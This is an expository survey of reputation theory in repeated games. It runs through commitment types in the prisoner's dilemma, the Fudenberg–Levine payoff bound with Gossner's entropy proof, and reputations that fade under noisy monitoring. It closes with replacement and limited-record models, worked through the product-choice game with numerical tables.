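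Now suppose the plan has Row cooperate in every round and Column defect in every third round. Column averages 7/6 and Row only 1/3, though this is still better for Row than the 0 he would get from mutual defection. If the commitment types follow this plan and punish any departure from it, and the prior doubt is still one in ten, a long enough game has an equilibrium in which a normal Row accepts this exploitation until near the end.

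The harder construction covers payoffs below those of the one-round equilibrium, down to the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player. (In the prisoner's dilemma, the two levels are the same.) Supporting payoffs this low requires harsher punishments, which may also hurt the punisher. When the last round is known, the threat to punish anyone who fails to punish would normally unravel backward from that round.

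For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by dividing the game into three phases. In the first and longest phase, both players follow the plan, and any departure starts a fixed number of rounds in which each holds down the other's payoff. A further departure restarts the punishment. In the short second phase, they complete any punishment already under way but do not respond to new departures. In the third phase, the commitment type plays the one-round equilibrium if its opponent did not depart in the second phase, and holds down the opponent's payoff otherwise. The risk of meeting this type deters normal players from departing in the second phase, which makes the threats in the first phase credible. The last two phases have a fixed length, so they become a small part of the game as N grows.

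This construction also requires a player who sees a departure in the second phase to conclude that the other is the commitment type. The theorem fails if the player concludes the opposite. Kreps objected that this belief was fragile, since a type that prefers the prescribed behaviour should be less likely to depart from it. Fudenberg and Maskin responded by changing the commitment type so that it sometimes acts at random in the second phase, and the required belief then follows from Bayes' rule. The change also shows how freely an analyst can tailor a type to the desired result.

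Tit-for-tat has one advantage over these made-to-order types. Kreps and colleagues proved that cooperation prevails in every sequential equilibrium of their first model, while Fudenberg and Maskin proved only that some equilibrium has the chosen payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem still weakens the claim that reputation explains cooperation. A small probability that a player is a tit-for-tat type leads to cooperation, but an equally small probability of another type can support regular exploitation. Anyone using the theory to explain cooperation therefore needs a reason to think that players suspect each other of playing tit-for-tat in particular.

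Doubts about the length of the game raise a similar problem. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* drops unusual types and instead assumes that the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge. A very small departure from common knowledge permits cooperation, but it also permits almost any other outcome that the folk theorem allows.

### Are some types more natural than others?

Despite their own result, Fudenberg and Maskin suggest using the theory to judge an equilibrium by the kind of irrationality it requires. A player might well suspect an opponent of returning good for good and bad for bad. It is harder to imagine a player suspecting an opponent of accepting exploitation every third round but retaliating if it happens more often.

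Tit-for-tat is also simple, and Kreps and colleagues note that it won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to limits on the strategies allowed. The restricted game had many equilibria with full cooperation and none with full defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibria of the finite game, defectors exploited cooperation until it eventually disappeared, although partial cooperation could last for long periods.

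In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman introduced rational players into an evolutionary model, so that the uncertainty Kreps and colleagues had assumed arises within the model. One testable prediction is that people cooperate more in societies where they move around less.

*Rational Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1993) reports some laboratory evidence that subjects arrive with a natural tendency to cooperate. This makes it reasonable for a player to believe that the opponent might be a cooperative type. That type still has to respond to defection, because an unconditional altruist would give a selfish opponent no reason to cooperate.

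The choice of type matters much less in some other games. Fudenberg and Levine found a minimum payoff for a patient player facing short-run players, and it holds in every Nash equilibrium as long as one possible type always takes the Stackelberg action. This result is little help in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players care about the future there, and the Stackelberg action is to defect, so a type that always takes it does nothing to encourage cooperation.

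### Replacing commitment types with rational ones

In *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) responded to a different objection, that commitment types are irrational, by showing that they need not be. Their model replaces each commitment type with a "twin", a player who is free to do anything and maximises an ordinary sum of payoffs, but does not know exactly what those payoffs are. Given the twin's beliefs, the commitment type's plan is the only one a rational player could follow.

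The twin expects that if he keeps to the plan until the last round, the others will then take an action he values. He also has a smaller stake in choosing the right action himself, and expects to learn from the others' behaviour which action that is. The hope of this reward keeps him to the plan until the last round. By then he can gain no further reward, so he does what he has learned is best, which is also what the plan prescribes.

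Weinstein and Yildiz encode these beliefs by adding further types, whose total probability can be as small as they like. The twin believes that his actions don't affect his payoff if his opponent is normal, so he chooses as though he were facing one of the added types, even though he thinks this unlikely. Normal players behave exactly as they did in the model with commitment types, so an observer could hardly distinguish the two models by their outcomes.

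This answers the objection that commitment types are irrational, but not that the choice of types is arbitrary. A twin exists for every plan, including those Fudenberg and Maskin designed to produce particular outcomes, and Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that their models are just as sensitive to the choice of types. The intricate beliefs are also hard to attribute to real people.

The method also needs large differences in payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that if it is common knowledge that the payoffs in each round are close enough to those of a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect throughout, however long the game. This result does not apply to Kreps and colleagues' second model, because a player's value of *a* might be below 1, which would make the round a different kind of game. Weinstein and Yildiz leave open how much of their result would hold if all players knew their own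 payoffs.

*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) studies players who do know their own payoffs, although in an infinitely repeated game with short-run opponents. In each period, a buyer decides whether to trust a patient seller, who then chooses high or low effort. Every type of seller would gain in the short run from low effort. The types differ only in their cost of high effort, which buyers don't know.

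Suppose buyers will trust the seller only if high effort is at least 50 per cent likely. A trusted seller earns 1 from low effort and 1 minus her cost from high effort, and this cost is either 0.2 or 0.6. If buyers knew her cost was 0.6, she could average at most 0.4. A seller with that cost who could commit to high effort exactly half the time would average 0.7. Pei's result implies that when buyers are unsure of her cost, a very patient high-cost seller can average up to about 0.62, however unlikely the lower cost is. A seller whose cost is 0.2 can average up to 0.8, the same as if buyers knew her cost.

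The high-cost seller benefits because buyers may mistake her for the low-cost one. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, buyers learn slowly, and a high-cost seller can rebuild her reputation after a period of low effort. Even the low-cost seller sometimes exerts low effort, so a lapse does not prove that the seller's cost is high.

Pei's approach helps us judge which commitment types are plausible, because the behaviour worth imitating comes from a player with her own incentives. In the seller's best equilibria, no type randomises between high and low effort every time buyers trust her. This counts against the commitment types in some earlier models, which randomise with the same probabilities in every period.

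However, Pei shows only how well the seller can do. In other equilibria, buyers never trust her and she earns nothing. When the buyer moves first, adding a commitment type would not rule out these equilibria, because a seller whom nobody trusts cannot show how she would have acted.

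## How much a patient firm can guarantee itself: the Fudenberg–Levine bound

In the product-choice game, the firm and the customer choose at the same time, so the firm's effort is recorded whichever product the customer buys. Even a firm that nobody trusts can therefore show how it behaves. In 1989, Fudenberg and Levine used this fact to find a lower bound on the firm's payoff that holds in every equilibrium.

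In Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, a long-run player faces a series of short-run players who each see all previous play. Suppose the short-run players assign some positive probability μ, however small, to a commitment type that always takes the Stackelberg action. Then the normal type's payoff in any Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the long-run player's discount factor δ approaches 1.

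In the product-choice game, the bound approaches 2, so the theorem rules out almost all the payoffs between 1 and 2 that a patient firm could otherwise earn in equilibrium. The chain-store results came from solving for the equilibrium market by market, which becomes very hard with many possible types. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, describes the key insight as bounding payoffs instead.

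### At most six doubting customers

Suppose μ is 0.01, and consider what a normal firm would earn if it made high effort in every period, whether or not its equilibrium strategy is to do so. A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the probability of high effort, p, is at most 1/2. The commitment type always makes high effort, so by Bayes' rule the firm's reputation after high effort is

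μ_{t+1} = μ_t / p.

If p is 1/2 or less, the reputation at least doubles. If p is higher, it rises by less or stays the same.

Six doublings take the reputation from 0.01 to 0.64. A seventh is impossible because it would take this probability above 1. At most six customers therefore buy the standard product from a firm that always exerts high effort. They may be spread out over the game, but the firm loses most if they come first, because it discounts later payoffs. In that case it earns 0 in the first six periods and 2 in every later one, for a payoff of 2δ⁶.

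The firm can always choose this strategy, so its equilibrium strategy must be at least as profitable. Its payoff in every Nash equilibrium is therefore at least 2δ⁶, which is 1.88 when δ is 0.99 but only 1.06 when δ is 0.9.

Manea's (2016) *Reputation* gives the general bound as δ^κ u* + (1 − δ^κ) u_min, where κ is the largest possible number of doubting periods, u* is the Stackelberg payoff, and u_min is the worst payoff the long-run player can get while taking the Stackelberg action. The next table shows how the bound for the product-choice game changes with the prior and the discount factor.

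| Prior μ | Most doubting periods | Bound at δ = 0.9 | Bound at δ = 0.99 | Bound at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

Bounds below 1 are useless, since the firm can get at least 1 by always making low effort. But a very patient firm gains almost as much from a one-in-a-million suspicion as from a one-in-a-hundred one, because the number of doubting periods grows only with the logarithm of 1/μ and does not depend on δ.

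Patience here depends partly on how likely the game is to continue. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) emphasises that the theorem requires the long-run player to expect to play for very many periods. A firm that is likely to close after a year may not have time to win over six doubting customers and then profit from their trust.

### What customers have to believe

The proof depends on the prior only through the probability of the committed firm. Customers may also suspect that the firm always makes low effort, or that it works hard for fifty periods and then stops. Such suspicions can change the equilibrium, but they cannot lower the bound below 2δ⁶. This partly answers Fudenberg and Maskin's objection that an analyst can support almost any outcome by choosing the right type. With short-run opponents, adding types does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the types include the Stackelberg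 type.

Like Milgrom and Roberts's model, the bound requires no special assumption about how customers interpret surprises, because the committed firm could have produced any unbroken record of high effort.

As Wolitzky points out, the record only has to convince customers that the firm will exert high effort, not that it is committed to doing so, since they may expect high effort from a normal firm too.

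### A good payoff without good behaviour

A guaranteed payoff close to 2 does not mean that the firm works hard, because it may earn as much another way. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, calculated how rarely a very patient long-run player can take the Stackelberg action in equilibrium. The limit arises because short-run players must make their best choice given what they expect, and the long-run player must average about as much as it could by imitating the commitment type.

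With the product-choice payoffs, their formula gives a minimum of one third. To see how, suppose that in two thirds of periods the firm makes high effort with probability one half and the customer buys the customised product. The firm then earns 2.5 on average. In the remaining third, it makes low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and the firm earns 1. Its overall average is 2, although it makes high effort only a third of the time. Customers average 1.33, compared with 3 if the firm always worked hard. (These shares are discounted, like the payoffs, so early periods count for more.)

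Li and Pei prove that an equilibrium close to this exists. When the firm's average rises above 2, a spell of low effort and standard products brings it back down. The firm therefore cannot gain by choosing when to make low effort, and if it departs from the pattern altogether, it earns only 1 from then on. In another equilibrium, the firm always makes high effort, and the theory does not determine which of the two occurs.

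Customers can get better work if the standard product becomes more attractive. With a subsidy of half a unit on the standard product, customers would buy the customised one only if high effort is at least 75 per cent likely. The firm's lowest possible frequency of high effort then rises from one third to three fifths, because the firm has to work harder to sell the product it profits from. Li and Pei find a similar effect in entry deterrence. A small subsidy for entrants makes an incumbent set low prices more often in the worst case, but a large enough subsidy makes entry worthwhile whatever the incumbent charges, so the incumbent stops setting low prices.

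### Noisy signals and Gossner's proof

Customers often cannot see a firm's effort, only a result that partly depends on it, such as whether a suit fits. Even a careful tailor sometimes makes a bad suit, so high effort now raises the firm's reputation only on average. Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to this case in 1992 using martingale theory, which studies random processes such as changing beliefs. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) introduced a simpler method that measures how badly customers predict what they will see.

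The measure is relative entropy. If the true probability of a signal x is p(x) and a customer's forecast is q(x), then

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible signals and the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the forecast is correct and positive otherwise.

Mailath and Samuelson begin the proof by supposing, as before, that a normal firm imitates the commitment type in every period. Customers assign probability μ to the firm being that type, so their forecast gives any record of signals at least μ times its true probability. The ratio p(x)/q(x) of a record's true probability to its forecast probability is therefore at most 1/μ, and the relative entropy is at most −log μ, which is about 4.6 when μ = 0.01.

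The chain rule for relative entropy implies that the error in forecasting a whole record equals the sum of the expected errors in forecasting each signal from the ones before it. The customers' expected errors therefore add up to no more than 4.6, however long the game lasts.

The next step is to find the smallest error that could lead a customer to buy the standard product. When effort is visible, she buys it only if she thinks high effort is at most 50 per cent likely, so her error is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives 6.6, so at most six customers can buy it, as before.

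Finally, let e be this smallest error. Each customer who buys the standard product costs the firm 2 in that period, so its payoff is at least

2 − 2(1 − δ)(−log μ)/e.

When effort is visible and δ = 0.99, the new formula gives 1.87, slightly less than the 1.88 from the direct proof, but it also works when signals are noisy.

Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which a good signal has probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. A customer who thinks the two effort levels equally likely expects a good signal half the time. If the firm is making high effort, her error is about 0.057, so the total of 4.6 allows at most about 81 such customers on average. The bound on the firm's payoff is 1.84 at δ = 0.999, but at δ = 0.99 it is 0.37, which is too low to be useful.

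Noise therefore means that the firm has to be much more patient. But reputation can also make a bigger difference in this case. With signals this noisy and no commitment type, Mailath and Samuelson note that the only sequential equilibrium outcome is low effort in every period, however patient the firm is. The firm earns 1, whereas a small doubt about its type guarantees a sufficiently patient firm nearly 2. (The guarantee applies to payoffs measured from the start of the game, and with noisy signals the reputation itself eventually fades.)

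### Committing to high effort slightly more than half the time

A firm could approach a payoff of 2.5 by publicly committing to a lottery that slightly favours high effort. The same proof shows how the firm might earn nearly as much without that public commitment if customers think there is a small chance that it is a commitment type that uses such a lottery every period.

Customers see the firm's effort but not the lottery behind it, so each period's effort is only a noisy signal of the firm's type. The closer the lottery's probability of high effort is to one half, the harder it is to distinguish from a lottery that would make customers choose the standard product. The following figures are again for a prior probability of 0.01 on the type being imitated.

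| Probability of high effort | Firm's average payoff when customers trust it | Smallest error of a doubting customer | Most doubting periods expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 2.33 | 0.057 | about 81 |
| 0.6 | 2.40 | 0.020 | about 229 |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 0.0002 | about 23,000 |

At δ = 0.999, a normal firm that imitates a commitment type exerting high effort with probability two-thirds is guaranteed a payoff of about 2.17. This exceeds the limit of 2 in the plain repeated game with visible effort, where the firm mixes only if it is indifferent. The commitment type mixes even when it is not indifferent, and the normal firm benefits from the chance of being mistaken for it.

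With enough patience, the guarantee can come as close to 2.5 as one likes, provided that customers consider suitable lotteries possible. It cannot reach 2.5, because when the tailor is careful exactly half the time, the customer is indifferent and might buy the standard product. This also demands more of customers' beliefs than before, since it is harder to imagine a customer suspecting that a tailor is careful at random 51 per cent of the time than suspecting that he is always careful.

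### When different strategies look the same

The bound can fail completely if customers move first, as they do in Pei's trust game. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a purchase game, in which a customer decides whether to buy and the firm chooses its effort only if she does. Both get 0 if she doesn't buy. If she buys, high effort gives each of them 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. The firm's Stackelberg action is high effort, with a payoff of 1.

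A customer will not buy if she thinks high effort is less than 50 per cent likely. Nobody then sees what the firm would have done, so the next customer has the same doubts and does not buy either. The game has a sequential equilibrium in which the firm earns 0, even though customers think it might be the committed type.

Gossner's method shows that the proof breaks down when customers don't buy. A customer who doesn't buy correctly expects to see no sale, so her forecasting error is zero. The limit on total errors therefore doesn't limit how many customers stay away. Game theorists say that the firm's high and low effort are observationally equivalent when nobody buys.

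Fudenberg and Levine recognised the problem in 1989 and modified their bound to allow for it. The modified bound assumes only that customers respond optimally to some strategy that would look the same to them as the firm's actual one. In the purchase game, it guarantees the firm nothing above 0.

Moving second does not harm the chain store in the same way. Whenever an entrant comes in, later entrants see whether the store fights. Its response is hidden only when an entrant stays out, which is what the store wants. When customers stay away from a firm, however, the firm loses both their business and the chance to prove them wrong.

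### Customers who see or remember less

The original theorem assumes that every customer sees the whole history. Real records are usually shorter and less detailed. For example, eBay published the number of positive and negative ratings a seller had received in the past six months, but not their order (Pei 2022, *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*).

In Pei's model, customers see only how often the seller took each action in the last K periods, and they do not know how long the seller has been in business. A patient seller can still guarantee itself close to the Stackelberg payoff, even if K is 1, as long as high effort costs the seller strictly less when customers trust it. This condition might hold if the more expensive product breaks down less often and so is cheaper to service. The theorem does not cover the product-choice table used here, because effort costs 1 whatever the customer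 buys.

The older proofs do not work here because customers forget, so evidence in the seller's favour does not build up. Pei instead shows that a normal seller would never spoil a clean record and later restore it. Restoring the record means exerting high effort when customers trust the seller less and effort costs more. If that were worthwhile, the seller would have done better to keep up the effort while customers trusted it and effort was cheaper.

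There is therefore at most one period in which a normal seller with a clean record exerts low effort. A customer who sees a clean record but does not know how long the game has lasted thinks it unlikely that she has arrived in that period, so she trusts the seller. This argument requires the seller to be very patient. If μ is 0.01 and customers need high effort to be more than 50 per cent likely, δ must be above about 0.995.

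Short memories can even be good for customers. Suppose customers see only the last K periods, K is large, and a normal seller makes low effort once every K periods. A customer who sees one lapse in the record knows that the seller is not committed, but she estimates the chance of another lapse now at only about 1/K, so she still buys. The seller can therefore lapse regularly without losing customers. Pei proves that this cannot happen if K is below a certain cutoff. The seller then makes high effort in almost every period in all equilibria, which the original theorem does not guarantee.

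The result depends on the payoffs and on what the record contains. Wolitzky describes a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers see the exact order of the seller's recent actions, and the seller is more tempted to exploit them when they trust it more. A seller with a clean record exploits customers, slowly regains their trust, and then exploits them again. According to Pei, a patient seller in that model can secure the Stackelberg payoff only if customers' memories are long enough, and the required length depends on μ.

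Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) gives a more discouraging result. Customers see the seller's last K actions in order and at least one earlier customer's choice. Pei constructs an equilibrium in which even a patient seller earns only the lowest payoff customers can force on it, although they believe it might be committed.

*Essays on reputation and repeated games* examines records that fade gradually. Short-run players see a random sample of past periods and are less likely to see older ones. If the chance of seeing old periods falls quickly enough, the long-run player always does whatever is best in the current period. Memory does not need to fade especially fast for reputation to lose its effect.

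### When customers also care who the firm is

In the product-choice game, customers care only about what the firm does, so its type matters only as evidence of its future effort. In other settings, customers often also care about something else that only the firm knows. Wolitzky's example is a restaurant that diners want to visit only if the chef is both talented and hard-working. Years of hard work would convince them that the chef will keep working hard, but not necessarily that the food will be good. If diners thought that untalented chefs worked harder to make up for it, hard work might even discourage them from visiting.

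Pei showed in 2020 that the bound can fail in such cases because a patient firm may have to choose between proving that it will work hard and appearing talented. Wolitzky reports that the bound holds again if customers have only two options and higher effort signals both greater talent and higher future effort. This requires, among other things, that talented firms find effort relatively more worthwhile and that customers gain more from buying when both talent and effort are high. Under related conditions, a patient firm must exert high effort in almost every period, because a lapse makes customers doubt both its talent and its future effort.

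## Why reputations fade when conduct is observed with noise, and how replacement keeps them alive

Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee concerns the firm's payoff from the first period onwards, not how long customers remain in doubt about its type. That doubt can last for ever if customers see effort itself, but Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that it cannot if they see only a noisy result of effort, such as whether a suit fits. When the firm is in fact normal, its reputation μ_t converges to zero with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium, however patient the firm is.

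The theorem assumes that every signal is possible after every action, so no single suit can prove that a tailor is careful or careless. It also assumes that customers could work out any fixed pattern of effort if they saw enough signals. With two effort levels and two signals, this only requires good suits to be more common after high effort than after low effort.

The remaining assumption is that customers have a single best reply to the commitment, and that the commitment and this reply are not an equilibrium of the stage game. High effort satisfies this assumption because a normal firm that sells the customised product would rather make low effort. A commitment to make high effort exactly half the time violates it because customers are then indifferent between the two products. They can therefore make the firm indifferent too, by buying the customised product sufficiently more often after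 a good signal than after a bad one. A normal firm can then behave like this commitment type forever, and customers may never learn which type it is.

### How lapses become cheap

Suppose a tailor makes a good suit with probability p = 0.9 after high effort and q = 0.3 after low effort. Customers think the tailor is equally likely to be committed or normal, and they expect a normal tailor to exert high effort nine times in ten. These beliefs are only for illustration and are not an equilibrium. Customers therefore expect a good suit with probability 0.9 from a committed tailor and 0.84 from a normal one.

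One bad suit lowers the tailor's reputation from 0.5 to 0.38. The next customer still expects careful work with probability 0.94, so she orders made-to-measure as before. The tailor can skimp on any one suit without losing the next order. But if he skimps on one suit in ten, he makes about 16 bad suits in every hundred instead of 10. This difference typically lowers his reputation to 0.01 after about 270 suits.

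The proof generalises this argument. A rational customer cannot expect her estimate to drift up or down, and an estimate without such drift that stays between 0 and 1 must eventually settle. Suppose it settles above zero even though the firm is normal. New signals must then have stopped changing customers' minds, which is possible only if they expect high effort from both types. They therefore buy the customised product whatever the latest signal was. The firm eventually realises this and makes low effort, which saves it 1 today and barely affects later sales. But customers expect high effort, and in equilibrium they cannot be wrong about this indefinitely, so the estimate can settle only at zero.

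The argument is shorter for equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the firm's current reputation. If a normal firm were certain to exert high effort, signals would not change its reputation or its later sales, so it would have no reason to exert that effort. It must therefore lapse with some probability in every period, and customers keep learning from the results.

The theorem does not apply under perfect monitoring, because a single lapse proves that the firm is normal. The threat of losing its customers for good can then keep a patient normal firm exerting high effort, so its reputation stays at μ forever. Mailath and Samuelson are uneasy about relying on such equilibria, because they have no counterpart when signals are noisy.

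The theorem also applies to commitment types that randomize, even if customers observe effort, because the effort they see is then only a noisy signal of the firm's type. Reputations for playing the mixed strategies that could earn a patient firm a payoff of nearly 2.5 are therefore also temporary.

### What the firm gains before its reputation fades

Without any doubt about its type, a patient firm with noisy signals can earn at most

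2 − (1 − p)/(p − q),

provided that 2p is greater than 1 + q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, this is about 1.83. The firm falls short of 2 because customers have to punish bad signals even when the firm has worked hard. Low effort saves the firm 1 and makes a bad signal 60 percentage points more likely, so a bad signal must cost it at least 1/0.6, or 1.67, in later profit. A hard-working firm still gets a bad signal one time in ten, and loses about 0.17 per period on average.

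If customers are even slightly unsure of the firm's type, the firm at first avoids most of this loss. With these signals and μ = 0.01, Gossner's method puts an upper bound of about 20 on the average number of doubting customers. A firm with δ = 0.999 therefore earns at least 1.96 in every equilibrium, which is more than it could earn in any equilibrium if customers knew it was normal.

The same firm will almost surely lose its reputation. The two results are compatible because they take limits in a different order. The payoff bound fixes μ and lets δ approach 1, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix δ and let time pass. As the firm's reputation falls, the patience it needs to profit from what remains rises and eventually exceeds the patience it has. In the example, the firm's guaranteed payoff stays above 1.83 until its reputation falls to about six in a billion. A lucky run of good signals can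 raise the reputation and restore the guarantee, but such runs become less and less likely.

A firm that loses its reputation may still make high effort. Cripps and colleagues show that if customers' purchases are public, play approaches an equilibrium of the game without hidden types. In the example, the firm's payoff in such equilibria ranges from 1 to 1.83, and in the better ones it still works hard for fear of punishment. But with the noisier signals from the previous section, low effort is the only outcome without hidden types. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium of the game with these signals and hidden types in which a patient firm expects a payoff above 1.75 at the start, yet almost certainly ends up making low effort in every period.

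The distant future can matter to economists and regulators even though the firm gives it little weight. A firm with δ = 0.999 gives the ten-thousandth period a weight of about 1 in 22,000 relative to the first. Cripps and colleagues argue that the distant future matters because an economist studying a market often does not know how old its relationships are. A regulator may also care about the ten-thousandth customer as much as the first.

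### Reputations the firm cannot see, and news it cannot control

In the original theorem, the firm can work out its own reputation because it sees everything that customers see. In many relationships, a player can't do this because the other side has private information. For example, a business partner's reading of a market price may depend on how much he produced, which only he observed. A player who can't work out its reputation may not know when a lapse would do it little harm, so one might hope that this uncertainty would keep it honest.

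Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, show that a player's reputation for commitment eventually disappears when conduct is observed with noise. They assume that each side could identify the other's actions from enough signals. If the partner becomes convinced that he faces a committed player and acts accordingly, the player eventually recognises this from the partner's behaviour and is tempted to lapse. The result covers partners who care about the future as well as short-run customers. They also find a rate of disappearance that applies to all equilibria, and show that reputations disappear in sufficiently long games with a known end.

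Customers may also learn about the firm from evidence unrelated to its effort, such as a former employee's account of how it is run. Mailath and Samuelson consider a game with visible effort in which such news arrives every period and points to the wrong type with probability α. The news eventually reveals the type whatever the firm does, so one might expect the payoff guarantee to vanish for a very patient firm.

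Some guarantee survives if the news is poor enough. A very patient firm is guaranteed about 1.94 if α is 0.45, and about 1.77 if α is 0.4. At 0.3 the guarantee is barely above the 1 that the firm could secure anyway, and when news is more accurate than this, the guarantee is worthless. Some guarantee can survive because high effort greatly surprises customers who have come to expect low effort, and the surprise can outweigh a lot of weak news.

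### Phelan's government

Customers learn the firm's type because it never changes and they have unlimited evidence about it. Mailath and Samuelson point out that a diner who has a bad meal at a favourite restaurant may suspect that the restaurant has changed, rather than conclude that she had always misjudged it. If types occasionally change unseen, customers can never be sure of the firm's current type. Past conduct becomes a less reliable guide, but the firm also has a continuing reason to show that it is still the good type.

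Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, used this idea to explain why governments break promises in the middle of their history. Standard reputation models do not easily explain this, because in them opportunistic governments imitate honest ones in every period, or until near the end. In Phelan's model, the government's type changes at random and households cannot see the change.

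Replacement undermines the threat that sustains good conduct under perfect monitoring. Suppose customers in the product-choice game plan to respond to a lapse by buying the standard product for ever. If they then see high effort, they will conclude that a committed firm has taken over and start buying the customised product again. A normal firm could therefore end its punishment by exerting high effort once, so the plan fails. Phelan finds that an opportunistic government must instead randomise in at least some periods of any equilibrium where behaviour depends only on current beliefs.

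Mailath and Samuelson adapt his model to the product-choice game with visible effort. Let r be the probability that a new firm replaces the current one after each period. While the firm's reputation is below one half, a normal firm randomises so that the overall chance of high effort is exactly one half. High effort then doubles the reputation by Bayes' rule, before an adjustment for possible replacement. If m is the share of newcomers who are committed, the reputation becomes

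μ_{t+1} = 2(1 − r)μ_t + rm

after high effort, and falls to rm after low effort. The next table takes r = 0.1, m = 0.2 and δ = 0.99.

| Periods of high effort since the last lapse | Reputation | Chance that a normal firm makes high effort | Overall chance of high effort | Chance that the customer buys customised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1 |
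| 2 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 |

A lapse saves the firm 1 but reduces the chance of selling the next customised product from 1 to 0.44. After allowing for discounting and the chance of replacement, that loss is also worth 1, so the firm is willing to randomise. A normal firm that survives five periods without a lapse then exploits its customers, and the cycle starts again.

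For the first few periods after a lapse, the chance of another stays at one half however long the firm has behaved well, so a customer cannot predict when the next will come. This matches Phelan's description of betrayals as erratic. A firm with a long clean record is less likely to lapse, which matches his finding that recent betrayers are more likely to betray again.

In the table, customers return in full after a single period of high effort, even though their beliefs recover slowly, whereas in Phelan's model trust returns only gradually. Customers in the table return at once because low effort always saves the firm 1, whichever product they buy, and Phelan's game does not have this feature.

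This equilibrium allows replacement at a fixed rate as long as 2δ(1 − r) > 1. But more frequent replacement is not necessarily better. Lukyanov and Ablyatifov model a government that taxes households who see noisy evidence of the public goods it delivers. In their model, trust supports more revenue when government types last longer and when monitoring improves.

### How rare replacement has to be

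Phelan's cycle is one equilibrium. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, found two payoff bounds that hold in every equilibrium, with noisy or perfect monitoring. One applies at the start of the game, and the other applies after any history that can occur in equilibrium, however bad the firm's record. In their model, each newcomer is committed with the same prior probability μ as the first firm.

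The proof extends Gossner's method. After any history, there is a chance of at least rμ that a committed firm has just arrived. This replaces μ in the calculation, so the reputation can never become too small to matter. The possibility that the committed firm will itself be gone later adds a further forecasting error of −log(1 − r) per period. If e is again the smallest error that could lead a customer to buy the standard product, the firm's payoff after any history is at least

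2 − 2[−(1 − δ) log(rμ) − log(1 − r)]/e.

The bound at the start has μ in place of rμ. The two guarantees below use the earlier signals (p = 0.9 and q = 0.3), μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.999.

| Chance of replacement per period | Guarantee at the start | Guarantee after any history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.95 | 1.89 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.96 | 1.84 |
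| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1.96 | 1.78 |

If replacement is frequent, a good record soon goes out of date and the firm gains little from building one. If it is extremely rare, customers who have decided that the firm is normal take longer to change their minds. The lasting guarantee is highest when the chance of replacement is close to 1 − δ, which is one in a thousand here. It then exceeds 1.83, the most that a firm known to be normal could earn.

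For both guarantees to approach 2, r must approach zero as δ approaches 1, but slowly enough that (1 − δ) log r also approaches zero. This weak requirement holds if r shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ, and fails only if r shrinks extremely fast, such as at the rate e^(−1/(1 − δ)). Like the original bound, the result concerns the firm's payoff and does not ensure that the firm works hard.

### Keeping customers from learning too much

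Reputations can also last without replacement if customers have too little evidence to identify the firm's type. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a simple case of a 2011 model by Liu, in which each customer sees only the firm's effort in the previous period. After high effort, the customer buys the customised product, and a normal firm exploits her by making low effort. After low effort, the customer buys the customised product with probability (2δ − 1)/(2δ), or 0.44 when δ is 0.9, and the firm makes high effort with probability one half.

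In the long run, a normal firm in this equilibrium makes high effort in a third of all periods, the same minimum that Li and Pei calculated for a very patient firm with full records. A customer who sees high effort knows that a normal firm would now exploit her, but she cannot tell whether the firm is normal or committed. The simple version requires her to believe that the firm is at least as likely to be committed as normal, whereas reputation models usually assume only a small probability of commitment. Liu's general model does not require this.

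Longer records produce the cycles of trust and exploitation mentioned in the previous section, which Liu and Skrzypacz studied in *Limited Records and Reputation*. A customer who finds a recent lapse in the record knows that the firm is normal. She may still trust it somewhat, because she expects it to be rebuilding its record to exploit a later customer who cannot see the lapse. The published version calls this growth of trust a reputation bubble. If records are long enough, a very patient firm's payoff guarantee holds after every history, not only at the start.

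A rating agency can preserve a reputation without these cycles. In a 2011 model by Ekmekci, which Mailath and Samuelson describe, an agency sees all the noisy signals about the firm but publishes only a current rating from a short scale. Customers see neither the signals nor the earlier ratings. They buy the customised product when the rating is high, and when it is low they punish the firm by buying the standard product for a while. The firm makes high effort whenever customers are not punishing it, and punishments are rare.

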